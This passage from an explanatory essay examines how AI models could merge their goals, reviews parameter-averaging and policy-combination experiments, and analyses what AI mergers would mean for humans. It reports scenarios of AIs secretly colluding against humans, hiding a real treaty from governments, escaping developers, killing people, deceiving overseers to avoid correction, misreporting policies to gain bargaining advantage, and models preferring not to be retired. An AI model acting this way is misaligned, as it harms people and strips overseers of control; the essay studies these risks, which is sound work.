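3. Average the copies' parameters, position by position. If a parameter is 0.2 in one copy and 0.6 in the other, an even mix sets it to 0.4.
4. Try several mixes and keep the one that best suits the user.

Networks are not linear, so there is no obvious reason why averaging their parameters should work. Rame and colleagues state two working hypotheses. The first is that a mix of the copies scores at least as high on every reward as the average of the copies' scores, weighted the same way. If one copy scores 10 on factual accuracy and the other scores 6, an even mix should score at least 8. The second, stronger hypothesis is that the mixes cover the whole Pareto frontier, so that for any trade-off between the rewards, some mix does as well as any network that the same kind of training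 could produce.

They tested the method on language models, image generators and a simulated walking robot, among other systems. They compared the mixes with networks retrained on weighted sums of rewards by measuring the area between each method's frontier and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better.

| Task | Averaged parameters | Retraining for each set of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing news | 0.367 | 0.340 |
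| Summarizing Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Captioning images | 0.140 | 0.140 |

Averaging and retraining on a mix of goals worked about equally well, although averaging needed only two training runs per task. With the walking robot, retraining on an even mix of speed and caution did slightly better than averaging. With the image generator, averaging did better. One copy of the generator was trained to score well on a model of human taste in photographs, and the other on a model trained partly on manga. Mixing 10% or 20% of the second copy into the first improved the score even on the first copy's own reward.

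The copies must start from the same pre-trained model. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that the order of the units within a layer of a network is arbitrary. We can swap two units, along with their connections, without changing what the network does. A layer of ten units has more than 3.6 million equivalent orderings. Two networks trained separately will almost certainly use different orderings, so averaging them blends units with unrelated functions. Copies of one pre-trained model keep the same ordering and stay close together during training. An even mix of two copies can perform worse than the copies do on average, and the maximum shortfall grows with the square of the distance between them.

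Rame and colleagues proved their hypotheses only approximately, and only in a simplified case where the rewards are quadratic functions of the parameters and curve along the same directions. The evidence for real networks is experimental.

### What a true merger of goals would do

For some language models, we can work out exactly what a merger of goals should do. Developers often train a model to maximize its reward minus a penalty for differing from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is a number β times a measure of how far the model's probabilities for different answers are from the reference model's. It keeps the model from getting high scores with strange answers.

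With the standard penalty, the best policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β),

where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for the answer and R(y) is its reward. Suppose that P and S are two models trained this way from the same reference, with the same β. Their successor should maximize w_P·R_P + w_S·R_S, minus the same penalty, with weights that add up to 1. If we put this sum into the formula, the exponential splits into two factors, and the successor's probability for y is proportional to

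π_P(y)^w_P · π_S(y)^w_S.

So the best policy for the weighted sum is the product of the two separate policies, each raised to the power of its bargaining weight, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives this formula and similar ones for other penalties. This is the same operation as geometric pooling, applied to answers instead of beliefs.

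Suppose a question has three possible answers. P prefers the first, S prefers the second, and the third is a compromise. The table compares two ways of combining their policies with equal weights.

| Policy | P's favorite | S's favorite | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| P alone | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| S alone | 5% | 70% | 25% |
| Product of the policies | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Average of the probabilities | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |

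The product makes the compromise the most likely answer, although neither P nor S would usually give it. Averaging the probabilities makes it the least likely. To see why the product is right, suppose that the reference model finds all three answers equally likely and β is 1. If S's favorite is worth 0 to P, then P's probabilities imply that the compromise is worth 1.61 to P and P's own favorite 2.64. S's values mirror these. With equal weights, each side's favorite has an average value of 1.32, and the compromise 1.61. The compromise stays the most likely answer if P's weight is between about 39% and 61%.

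Averaging the probabilities amounts to tossing a coin to decide whether P or S will answer. Each then has an expected reward of 1.39, compared with 1.44 from the product. The difference is small because the penalty keeps the product from putting all its probability on the compromise, which Dai's successor would choose every time.

The penalty also makes the formula possible. Without it, P and S would each always give their favorite answer, and nobody could tell from their policies how they rank the others. Shi and colleagues give an example with four answers, where each model has a different favorite. Of the other two answers, one is worth ½ to both models and is the best compromise, and the other is worth 0 to both. The models behave the same whichever of the two is the compromise, so no method that uses only their policies can reliably find it.

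In practice, the method runs all the models and combines their predictions for each token (a word or part of a word). This only approximates the formula, which applies to whole answers. On a test that gave equal weight to helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, the method still achieved 12.8% more reward overall than averaging parameters. Retraining balanced harmlessness and humor better, but required more computation.

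The models don't need the same design, as long as they divide text into the same tokens. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, giving the coding model 75% of the weight. The combination solved 45% of a set of programming problems, compared with 42% for the coding model alone, and also did better at mathematics. In *Merge and Guide*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out the drawback that every model has to stay in memory and run at the same time.

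### How parameter averaging differs

Averaging parameters generally gives a different result from either multiplying or averaging the probabilities. A language model scores each possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities by taking exponentials, so averaging two models' scores is the same as multiplying their probabilities in the way the formula requires. If the models differ only in the final linear layer that computes the scores, averaging their parameters averages the scores, and the result is exactly the product.

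Differences in earlier layers break this link. Suppose part of a network multiplies two parameters together. If both parameters are 2 in one model and −2 in the other, both models get 4. Averaging the models sets each parameter to 0, so the merged model gets 0 instead of 4. Shi and colleagues point out that the attention layers of language models allow sign changes like this one.

They also prove that the second hypothesis behind rewarded soups can fail. For the standard penalty, and for almost all the others they consider, there are cases where no average of the parameters gives the best policy for a weighted sum of rewards. Averaging is therefore not guaranteed to find the Pareto-optimal policy that the parties want. Even when some average does give that policy, bargaining weights of 60-40 may not correspond to a 60-40 mix of parameters. The theorem shows only that the hypothesis can fail,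 so we need experiments to find out how often it does.

### A robot that serves neither teacher

Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, found a clear failure of parameter averaging in a simulated running robot. One scripted teacher prefers fast running and the other prefers slow, energy-efficient movement. They trained one policy for each teacher from the same starting parameters, then averaged the two policies in different proportions. The table shows each teacher's average score over five repetitions of the experiment.

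| Share of the second teacher's policy | First teacher's score | Second teacher's score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,332 | 1,485 |
| 40% | 1,029 | 636 |
| 50% | 820 | 498 |
| 60% | 896 | 546 |
| 80% | 2,428 | 1,548 |

Both teachers score much lower with the even mix than with a mix that strongly favors either one. Moving from 50% to 80% roughly triples both scores, so the even mix is far from Pareto-optimal and the second hypothesis fails in this case. If P and S merged this way and insisted on equal treatment, they would choose the worst mix in the table.

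The teachers' goals overlapped considerably, so they don't explain the poor result. Both teachers' scores combined the same two measures, weighted 60-40 for one teacher and 40-60 for the other. Adikari and colleagues also trained a set of six policies directly on different trade-offs. On a measure that counts the worse-off teacher twice as much as the other, this set scored 4,886, while the scores for the 80% mix work out to about 1,840. The comparison somewhat favors the trained policies because it uses only the best run in each set. But the gap is large, which suggests that good compromises existed and averaging didn't find them.

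The two policies had the same starting point, so a shared starting point is not enough by itself. Rame and colleagues had stressed that the networks must also start from a good pre-trained model, because this keeps them from drifting apart. They also noted that averaging fails for networks trained from scratch.

### 2,415 pairs of image models

Even with good pre-training, the result depends on which networks we merge. In *Model soups need only one ingredient*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026) merged every possible pair of 70 versions of one image-recognition model, 2,415 pairs in all. They tested each merged model on the task the versions were trained for and on five sets of less familiar images, such as sketches. A substantial fraction of the merged models did worse on both kinds of test than the better of the two models they were made from, and only some pairs produced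 a model that improved on both.

In the pairs that improved, the two models had changed in similar directions during training. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of changes point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Choosing models by this measure worked about as well as choosing them by their test results.

This evidence bears on P and S only indirectly. All 70 models had the same goal and differed only in their training settings. The study also used Model Stock, which averages the two sets of changes to the original model, then shrinks that average if the changes point in different directions. It keeps two thirds of the average at a cosine similarity of 0.5 and none of it at 0. Beating the better parent is also harder than matching the parents' average, which is all the first hypothesis requires. Still, if merging can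 do harm when the goals are identical, we shouldn't expect it to be reliable when they conflict.

### Equal mixes, unequal influence

A 50-50 mix of parameters can also give one goal almost all the influence. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, trained two copies of the small language model Gemma-3-1B-IT. One learned to grade how harmful a medical request is on a scale from 0 to 3, and the other learned to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. The researchers then merged the copies in equal parts by four common methods.

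| Model | Correct harm grades | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Grading copy | 77.0% | 0.8% |
| Refusing copy | 0.8% | 88.0% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% |
| The other three methods | 0.6% to 12.9% | 81.2% to 85.3% |

The merged models kept nearly all of the refusal behavior but lost nearly all of the grading ability. Random guessing among the four grades would be right 25% of the time. The two copies' parameter changes weren't opposed (their cosine similarity was 0.011), but the copy trained to refuse had changed four to five times as much in every layer, and its training set was about 29 times as large.

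When Choudhary and colleagues trained both copies on the same amount of data, the plain average still graded only 10.5% of requests correctly, and its refusal rate for harmful requests fell to 59%. One of the other methods reversed the original result, grading 20% of requests correctly and refusing 29% of harmful ones. Unequal changes are therefore a better explanation for which skill survives than for why neither merger kept both. The experiment used one small model and one pair of skills, so larger models might behave differently.

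A network whose parameters changed more during training can have too much influence in a parameter average, much as a utility function with a larger scale does in an unadjusted sum. An AI might therefore gain influence over the successor simply by training for longer.

The product formula has a similar problem. Suppose P trained with a penalty of β = 0.5 and S with β = 1. P's policy is then more extreme than it would have been with β = 1, and multiplying the two policies with equal exponents counts P's reward twice as much as S's. The parties can correct for this only if they know how each was trained.

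### When one of the networks is unsafe

If averaging combines what networks have learned, it should combine their faults too. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, tested several popular ways of merging language models and found that the methods pass on misalignment as well as expertise, so one unsafe model can make the merged model unsafe even if the others are safe. They propose generating examples of safe behavior and using them to guide the merging. Developers have to repeat this process for every new merger.

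Merging can also make a model safer. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025) started with models specialized in a technical field, which often lose some of their safety training. Mixing in the parameter changes from a safety-trained model made the specialized models safer while keeping them useful.

Merging can also make a model less safe when the other model is not itself unsafe. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixed each of two safety-trained models with its version from before that training. Their scores on a test of toxic language fell to about the level of the original models, while their scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that such a mix is always at least as safe as the original model, which is already public. This fits its results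 but is not a general rule. The running robot's even mix did worse for both teachers than the mixes on either side of it, and safety could dip in the same way.

Combining policies directly can do more damage, because the weights can be negative. Shi and colleagues combined a model trained to give better answers with one trained to give safer answers. The first model alone scored −8.26 for harmlessness. With a weight of 5 on the first model and −4 on the safer one, the score fell to −14.88, and the combination enthusiastically answered a question about arson. A negative weight steers the combination away from the answers the safer model is likely to give, so the safer model provided the information needed to produce a harmful model without anyone training one. Averaging parameters with the same weights produced only a single word repeated over and over.

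A merged model's safety is hard to verify. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) points out that Hammoud and colleagues judged safety from the models' answers to a fixed list of prompts. A model can pass such a test and still give in to an attacker who keeps rewording a request. The paper proposes a repair that needs no new data. The method compares a model with a copy whose refusals have been disabled, finds the parameter changes that weaken refusal, and removes them from each new skill before merging.

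### From averaged networks to agents that bargain

In each of these experiments, the same people controlled all the networks. They chose the mix after seeing the results, and no network could refuse the merger, threaten the others or fight. So the experiments can't show whether two AIs would agree to merge, or on what terms.

They also don't show whether an averaged network would keep pursuing both goals in untested situations. Most of the tests scored answers or movements on tasks like those used in training, and many of the rewards were easy to reconcile, such as completeness and factual accuracy in a summary. P and S would be giving everything they own to a successor that will face choices neither has foreseen. This evidence is consistent with Barnett's doubt that averaging would produce an agent that reliably pursues both sets of values, particularly for separately trained networks.

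If P and S have different designs, they can't average their parameters, because the parameters don't correspond. They could still multiply their policies if they shared a set of possible actions and a reference policy. But both would have to keep running, so this is closer to a joint decision rule than to Dai's merger. Either could also manipulate the result by misreporting its policy. In the example with three answers, S could claim to give P's favorite only 0.1% of the time, its own favorite 90% of the time and the compromise 9.9% of the time. The merged policy would then give S's favorite 54% of the time, up from 30%. S's expected reward would rise from 1.44 to 2.05, and P's would fall to 0.82.

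Bargaining agents could still borrow one idea from rewarded soups, which is to measure what each mix does before choosing one. If P and S could build and test many candidate successors before handing anything over, they could bargain over the measured results instead of over weights whose effects are hard to predict. Both could then easily reject an even mix like the running robot's. But each party would have to trust that the tests were honest and that the successor would behave the same way after the handover.

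## What a merger between AIs would mean for humans

So far, each deal has had to satisfy only P and S. Suppose humans live on 1% of the resource, and a successor could easily take it from them. If the successor leaves the humans alone and divides the other 99% equally, P and S each get a utility of 0.704. If it takes the last 1% too, each gets 0.707. Sparing the humans is therefore not Pareto-optimal for P and S, and a successor that carries out their deal perfectly will dispossess the humans for a tiny gain.

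Counting humans as a third party doesn't change this by itself. If P and S each have half of the resource and humans have nothing, the outcome is Pareto-optimal for all three, because anything given to humans would have to come from P or S. This outcome corresponds to giving humans a weight of 0 in a weighted sum. A party's protection in bargaining comes from what it could do without a deal.

A merger can weaken that protection. Suppose P and S each have 45% of the world's military strength and humans have 10%. Any two of the three can outmatch the third, so humans are as useful an ally as either AI. Once P and S merge, their successor has 90% and doesn't need an ally.

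### Two forecasts written as fiction

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional scenario that shows how such a merger might happen. In one of its two endings, an American company races ahead with an AI it can't control. By 2028, this AI, Agent-5, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent-2, both have goals that their developers didn't intend, and they secretly agree to support each other against humans. Both countries arm themselves until, in 2029, they accept a peace deal that the AIs proposed. A jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replaces both AIs. It is supposed to want America and China to flourish, but it has the real goals of the AIs it replaced. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories, and it stores scans of their brains.

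In the other ending, the company slows down and builds Safer-4, which does what its American overseers want. DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China, and the two AIs divide space according to their power. This time Consensus-1 enforces a treaty. The AIs give both governments a public version of the treaty, but only the Americans learn about the real one.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) adds a third AI. Agent-4 escapes from its American developer and allies with the Chinese AI Deep-2. They gain influence over many countries' weapons, then negotiate with Elara-3, an AI loyal to the United States. Here too, a new AI called Consensus-1 enforces the agreement.

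| Ending | AIs that make the deal | What humans get |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 | Nothing |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 | Earth and most of space, under American leadership |
| 2026 scenario | Deep-2, Agent-4 and Elara-3 | Earth and 25% of space, under American leadership |

Only the race ending describes a full merger. In the other two, the parties keep their own goals and Consensus-1 acts as a referee. Even there, the human share goes to the people whose AI took part in the negotiations. In the 2026 scenario, Elara-3 helps overthrow the Chinese government, which learns too late that Deep-2 has betrayed it.

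In that scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 end up with 75% of space, even though shortly before the negotiations they give themselves only a 10% chance of taking over. They can demand this much because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths that a war would cause, and would rather have a small share for certain than risk everything. An AI that cares about human lives can therefore lose a lot in bargaining with AIs that don't. Disliking risk would not be enough on its own to justify accepting such a small share. If the American side valued space by the square root of its share and had a 90% chance of winning, it should accept 25% only if war would destroy at least 69% of what it won.

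These stories are fictional forecasts. Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027*, according to its website, but they admit that much of it is guesswork, and they don't recommend the choices made in either ending. The 2026 scenario's main author took the idea of Consensus-1 from the earlier scenario, so the two are not independent evidence that AIs would merge. The author did so after running into problems with two other endings, one without Consensus-1 and one in which it upheld the interests of many nations. The author also considered it just as plausible that the treaty would collapse into world war, and chose the peaceful branch partly because it was easier to work out.

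### Laws that AIs no longer need

Hanson argues for relying on shared law over shared values, even when humans have few skills left to sell. If robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected our property, we could live comfortably on our savings.

In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai warns that working to preserve today's legal institutions for the age of AI would probably be futile, because AIs that can merge don't need law among themselves. Dai also thinks that even a comfortable retirement for humans would waste most of the future's potential.

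In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects that no single AI will become strong enough to overthrow existing institutions by surprise. He thinks AIs with their own goals would instead campaign for legal rights, get jobs and trade their labor for property, and that humans might well gain from this.

Gains from trade don't guarantee that the stronger side will keep trading. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) illustrates this with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia can make them all in 26 hours, while Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps them for hot dogs, it saves one hour and Sylvania saves five, even though Freedonia is better at making both. But the calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist. If Freedonia could save more than an hour by seizing and using Sylvania's land,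 it would gain more from conquest than from trade. The weaker side may also produce too little to support itself. After cars arrived, horses could still do useful work, but it was often worth less than their hay.

Dai's warning is strongest once all the powerful AIs have merged, and Barnett's forecast is more plausible before then. But law could survive a merger. AI Futures Project compares its treaty AI to a government that people accept so that their neighbors can't rob them. Such an AI could protect human property indefinitely if its designers included that in the treaty. That protection depends on whether humans, or an AI acting for them, have a say in the terms.

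### AIs that humans can correct

Dai's second warning concerns corrigible AIs, which let humans shut them down or modify them and don't build successors that would resist this. Dai argues that such an AI seems unable to merge with one that isn't corrigible or is corrigible in a different way.

Suppose P is corrigible and S isn't. If their successor is corrigible, P's overseers could later delete staples from its goal. Let q be the chance that they delete them before any staples are made. S then expects 0.707 × (1 − q) from an even merger and 0.4 from war, so it should agree only if q is below about 43%. A merger is possible if S thinks the overseers are unlikely to use their power, but S would then have a reason to make sure they never do, perhaps by deceiving them.

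If the successor isn't corrigible, P's overseers lose control permanently. P should refuse such a merger unless its overseers approve it. In the 2026 scenario, the White House gives its approval after Elara-3 reports the whole negotiation. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 puts the treaty above any later orders or attempts to retrain it. In both stories, people get their share by giving up the power to reverse their decision later.

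Two corrigible AIs can have the same problem if they answer to different people. An American AI and a Chinese one could build a successor that accepts changes only when both governments approve. This would protect the deal but make it hard to fix a mistake that benefits one of the governments.

Dai concludes that developers who want safe AIs to stay competitive must also preserve those AIs' ability to coordinate with other AIs. Otherwise, AIs that nobody can correct might merge and outcompete the corrigible ones. How much this would disadvantage corrigible AIs depends on how much better merging is than trading by contract, which they could still do.

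AI Futures Project lists other differences between AIs that serve humans and AIs that don't. AIs that serve humans can prove their loyalty more easily because they have nothing to hide, and humans can give them more computing power. The other AIs can break laws, act without asking permission and attack wherever attacking is easier than defending. These differences don't establish which side would win, but they suggest that human support could partly make up for the loyal AIs' inability to merge.

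### Pressure to simplify human values

In later discussions with Ngo, Dai raised the related worry that if agents with explicit utility functions can merge easily, humans and the AIs that serve them may feel forced to adopt such functions too. They would do so to join the winning coalition or to defend themselves against it, probably before they understood what their utility functions should be.

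Ngo's example of this pressure is a small council that decides how the world will use advanced AI. The country with the simpler interests joins first. A dictator's country could easily join in exchange for a seat for the dictator, but a democracy would find it harder because its citizens might not want their current leader to have that much power.

Suppose humans are as strong as S in the original example, and two ideals seem equally likely to be what they would want after a century of thought. A merger gives them half of the resource. If the successor lets them decide later, they get a utility of 0.707. If it can accept only a fixed goal, they can split their half between the two ideals and get 0.5, because only a quarter of the resource will serve the right one. War would give them only 0.4, even if they could use anything they won for the right ideal. They should therefore accept the fixed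 goal, although it gives them nearly a third less utility than a more flexible merger would.

One reply is that the human side could offer a simple goal that leaves the details open, such as keeping people alive and later giving them resources to use as they choose. This would remove much of the need to spell out values that nobody can write down yet. But S would have to check that the successor interprets the instruction as S does. Both sides would also have to agree on who counts as human and what counts as a free choice, and the successor might have ways to influence that choice.

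### What a small weight buys

Some people hope that humans would get at least a small weight in the successor's goal. The value of that weight depends on the shape of the utility functions. Suppose humans have a weight of 0.01, an AI has 0.99, and both have the same kind of utility function.

If utility is proportional to resources, humans get nothing, as in the cake case. If utility is the square root of resources, the successor shifts resources until the last unit adds equally to both terms. At that point, the ratio of the shares is the square of the ratio of the weights, (0.01/0.99)², or about 1 to 9,800. If utility is the logarithm of resources, the shares equal the weights.

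For scale, suppose the resource is the Sun's entire output. According to Yudkowsky, about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of it reaches Earth.

| Utility functions | Humans' share | Compared with the sunlight that reaches Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to resources | 0 | None |
| Square root | about 0.01% | about 220,000 times as much |
| Logarithm | 1% | about 22 million times as much |

The logarithmic case is unusual because a logarithm falls without limit as the share approaches zero. Logarithmic utility therefore can't fit on a scale from 0 to 1, and any positive weight guarantees humans some share.

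Humans could also want something specific that takes few resources. Suppose their utility is 1 if Earth keeps its sunlight and 0 otherwise, while the AI's is still proportional to its resources. Sparing Earth then adds 0.01 to the successor's total utility and subtracts less than a billionth, so the successor spares Earth. It gives humans nothing else, because nothing else would raise their utility.

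Even a weight of 0.01 may be more than humans could obtain by bargaining. Suppose that an AI would certainly win a war against humans and leave them with nothing, but would lose a small fraction c of the resource in the fighting. With square-root utilities, the Nash solution gives humans about c/3 of the resource. A weight of 0.01 gives them about 0.01%, so to bargain for that much they would have to be able to destroy about 0.03% of everything the AI could ever use. If they could destroy only a millionth, they would get a third of a millionth, which is still over 700 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. But they would have to make the deal while they could still cause this damage, and they would need a way to make the AI keep it afterwards.

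### An AI that bargains for humans

Humans may not need to bargain for themselves if one of the AIs bargains for them. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that humanity is probably safer with many superintelligent AIs than with one. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If a single AI defeats all the others, humans have a 10% chance of a good outcome. In a large population, about a tenth of the AIs will share human values, and they can form alliances, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein regard their conclusion as tentative because humans might die as bystanders in long wars between AIs.

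If each of ten AIs independently has a 10% chance of sharing human values, the chance that at least one does is 65%. But if developers all use the same flawed training methods, that chance could remain close to 10% however many AIs they build. An AI that shares human values must also get into the coalition. In Treutlein's example of three bargainers, the first two could do better by making a deal without the third, and nine AIs might similarly decide that they don't need the tenth.

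A merger between AIs would reduce the danger to human bystanders, because AIs that have merged don't fight each other. But once the merger is complete, humans have only the weight that their representative won for them in the merged utility function. If that weight turns out to be too small, there is no rival AI left for them to join.

### Cheap to spare, if anyone cares

Another reason for hope is that humans need very little of an enormous universe. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. This would reduce the resources the AI could eventually reach by well under a billionth. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* similarly estimates that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone.

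Yudkowsky replies that even giving up very little isn't worthwhile to an agent that doesn't want what it would get in return. The sunlight that reaches Earth is the same share of the Sun's output as $77 is of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because you ask.

Both arguments are correct, and they are compatible under the weighted sum. Humans with a weight of 0 get nothing, however few resources they need, but even a small positive weight can be enough for a request that takes few resources. The dispute is therefore about whether AIs will care about humans at all. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that they will care at least slightly, or that someone else, such as an alien civilization, will compensate them for keeping humans alive. He expects such a small motive to fail about a fifth of the time, because the AI is too impatient, never gets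 around to acting on such a minor goal, or competition keeps AIs from slowing down.

Merging would help with the last of these problems, since a single successor has no rival to race against. It could also preserve one parent's slight concern for humans. Suppose that P's utility rises by a millionth of its full range if humans survive, that S doesn't care either way, and that saving humans uses a billionth of the resource. If both AIs otherwise value the resource in proportion to its amount, the successor will save humans whenever P's weight is above about 0.1%. But if P and S simplify their goals to make them easier to check, a motive this small could be among the first things they leave out.

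Slight concern for humans does much less to prevent deaths during a takeover, when killing people may help the AI to win. Overall, Greenblatt estimates that if AIs take over, about half of all people will die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin argues that either relatively few deaths or extinction is more likely than anything in between, because humans would fight back instead of letting factories gradually crowd them out. Neither estimate is specific to mergers, and both rely heavily on judgment.

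Ngo suggests that even AIs with very simple goals might have a reason to be generous. If powerful agents regularly spent some of their resources on what their weaker ancestors valued, each generation would have less reason to fight the next. Ngo calls this the generational contract. It works best when every generation expects a stronger successor to treat it the same way. A successor that has absorbed all its rivals can choose its own replacement, so it has less to fear. It might still keep the contract if it expected to meet more powerful aliens, or if humans had handed over power only because they could verify that it would.

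### Proposed safeguards

Most proposals try to give humans a place in the deal or to make a deal against them less attractive. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that if developers learn to align a superintelligent AI with a written specification, they can also align one with a treaty. Two countries could then use the same technique as the AIs in the story, having their AIs design a treaty AI and replacing their chips in stages while both sides watch. If one country broke the agreement when 30% of its own chips were running the new AI, it would have to fight that 30% as well as the other country.

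This works only if people know what the treaty AI will do. In the 2026 scenario, many leaders agree to its creation because they think the treaty covers much less than it does. According to the scenario, the inspections succeed only because people had already invested in the technology for them, such as hardware that reveals whether a data center is training new AI. But inspecting chips would not have exposed the secret part of the deal. To discover it, people would have had to monitor the AIs' communications and understand the goal the AIs were building.

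Countries could also write an AI's constitution together. According to the summary of Wiblin's interview with the philosopher Will MacAskill, this would make the AI less likely to be entirely loyal to one head of state. It would also bring more people into the deal before the AIs start bargaining, though countries that took no part would still be left out.

A less demanding measure is to give AIs what they want when doing so takes few resources. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* mentions that some current models may prefer not to be retired, or to keep speaking publicly through a blog. An AI that already has what it wants would gain less from joining other AIs against humans. But this isn't a permanent solution, because there would still be a high risk of AIs taking control if they became vastly more powerful than humanity. It also does little about an AI whose goals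 have no limit, such as one that wants as many paperclips as possible.

Yudkowsky proposes an international treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on building it until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports doing so. A ban avoids the problem of excluded parties because humans would remain the only negotiators. The other safeguards assume that superintelligent AIs will exist, so people would need to put these safeguards in place before the AIs can merge.
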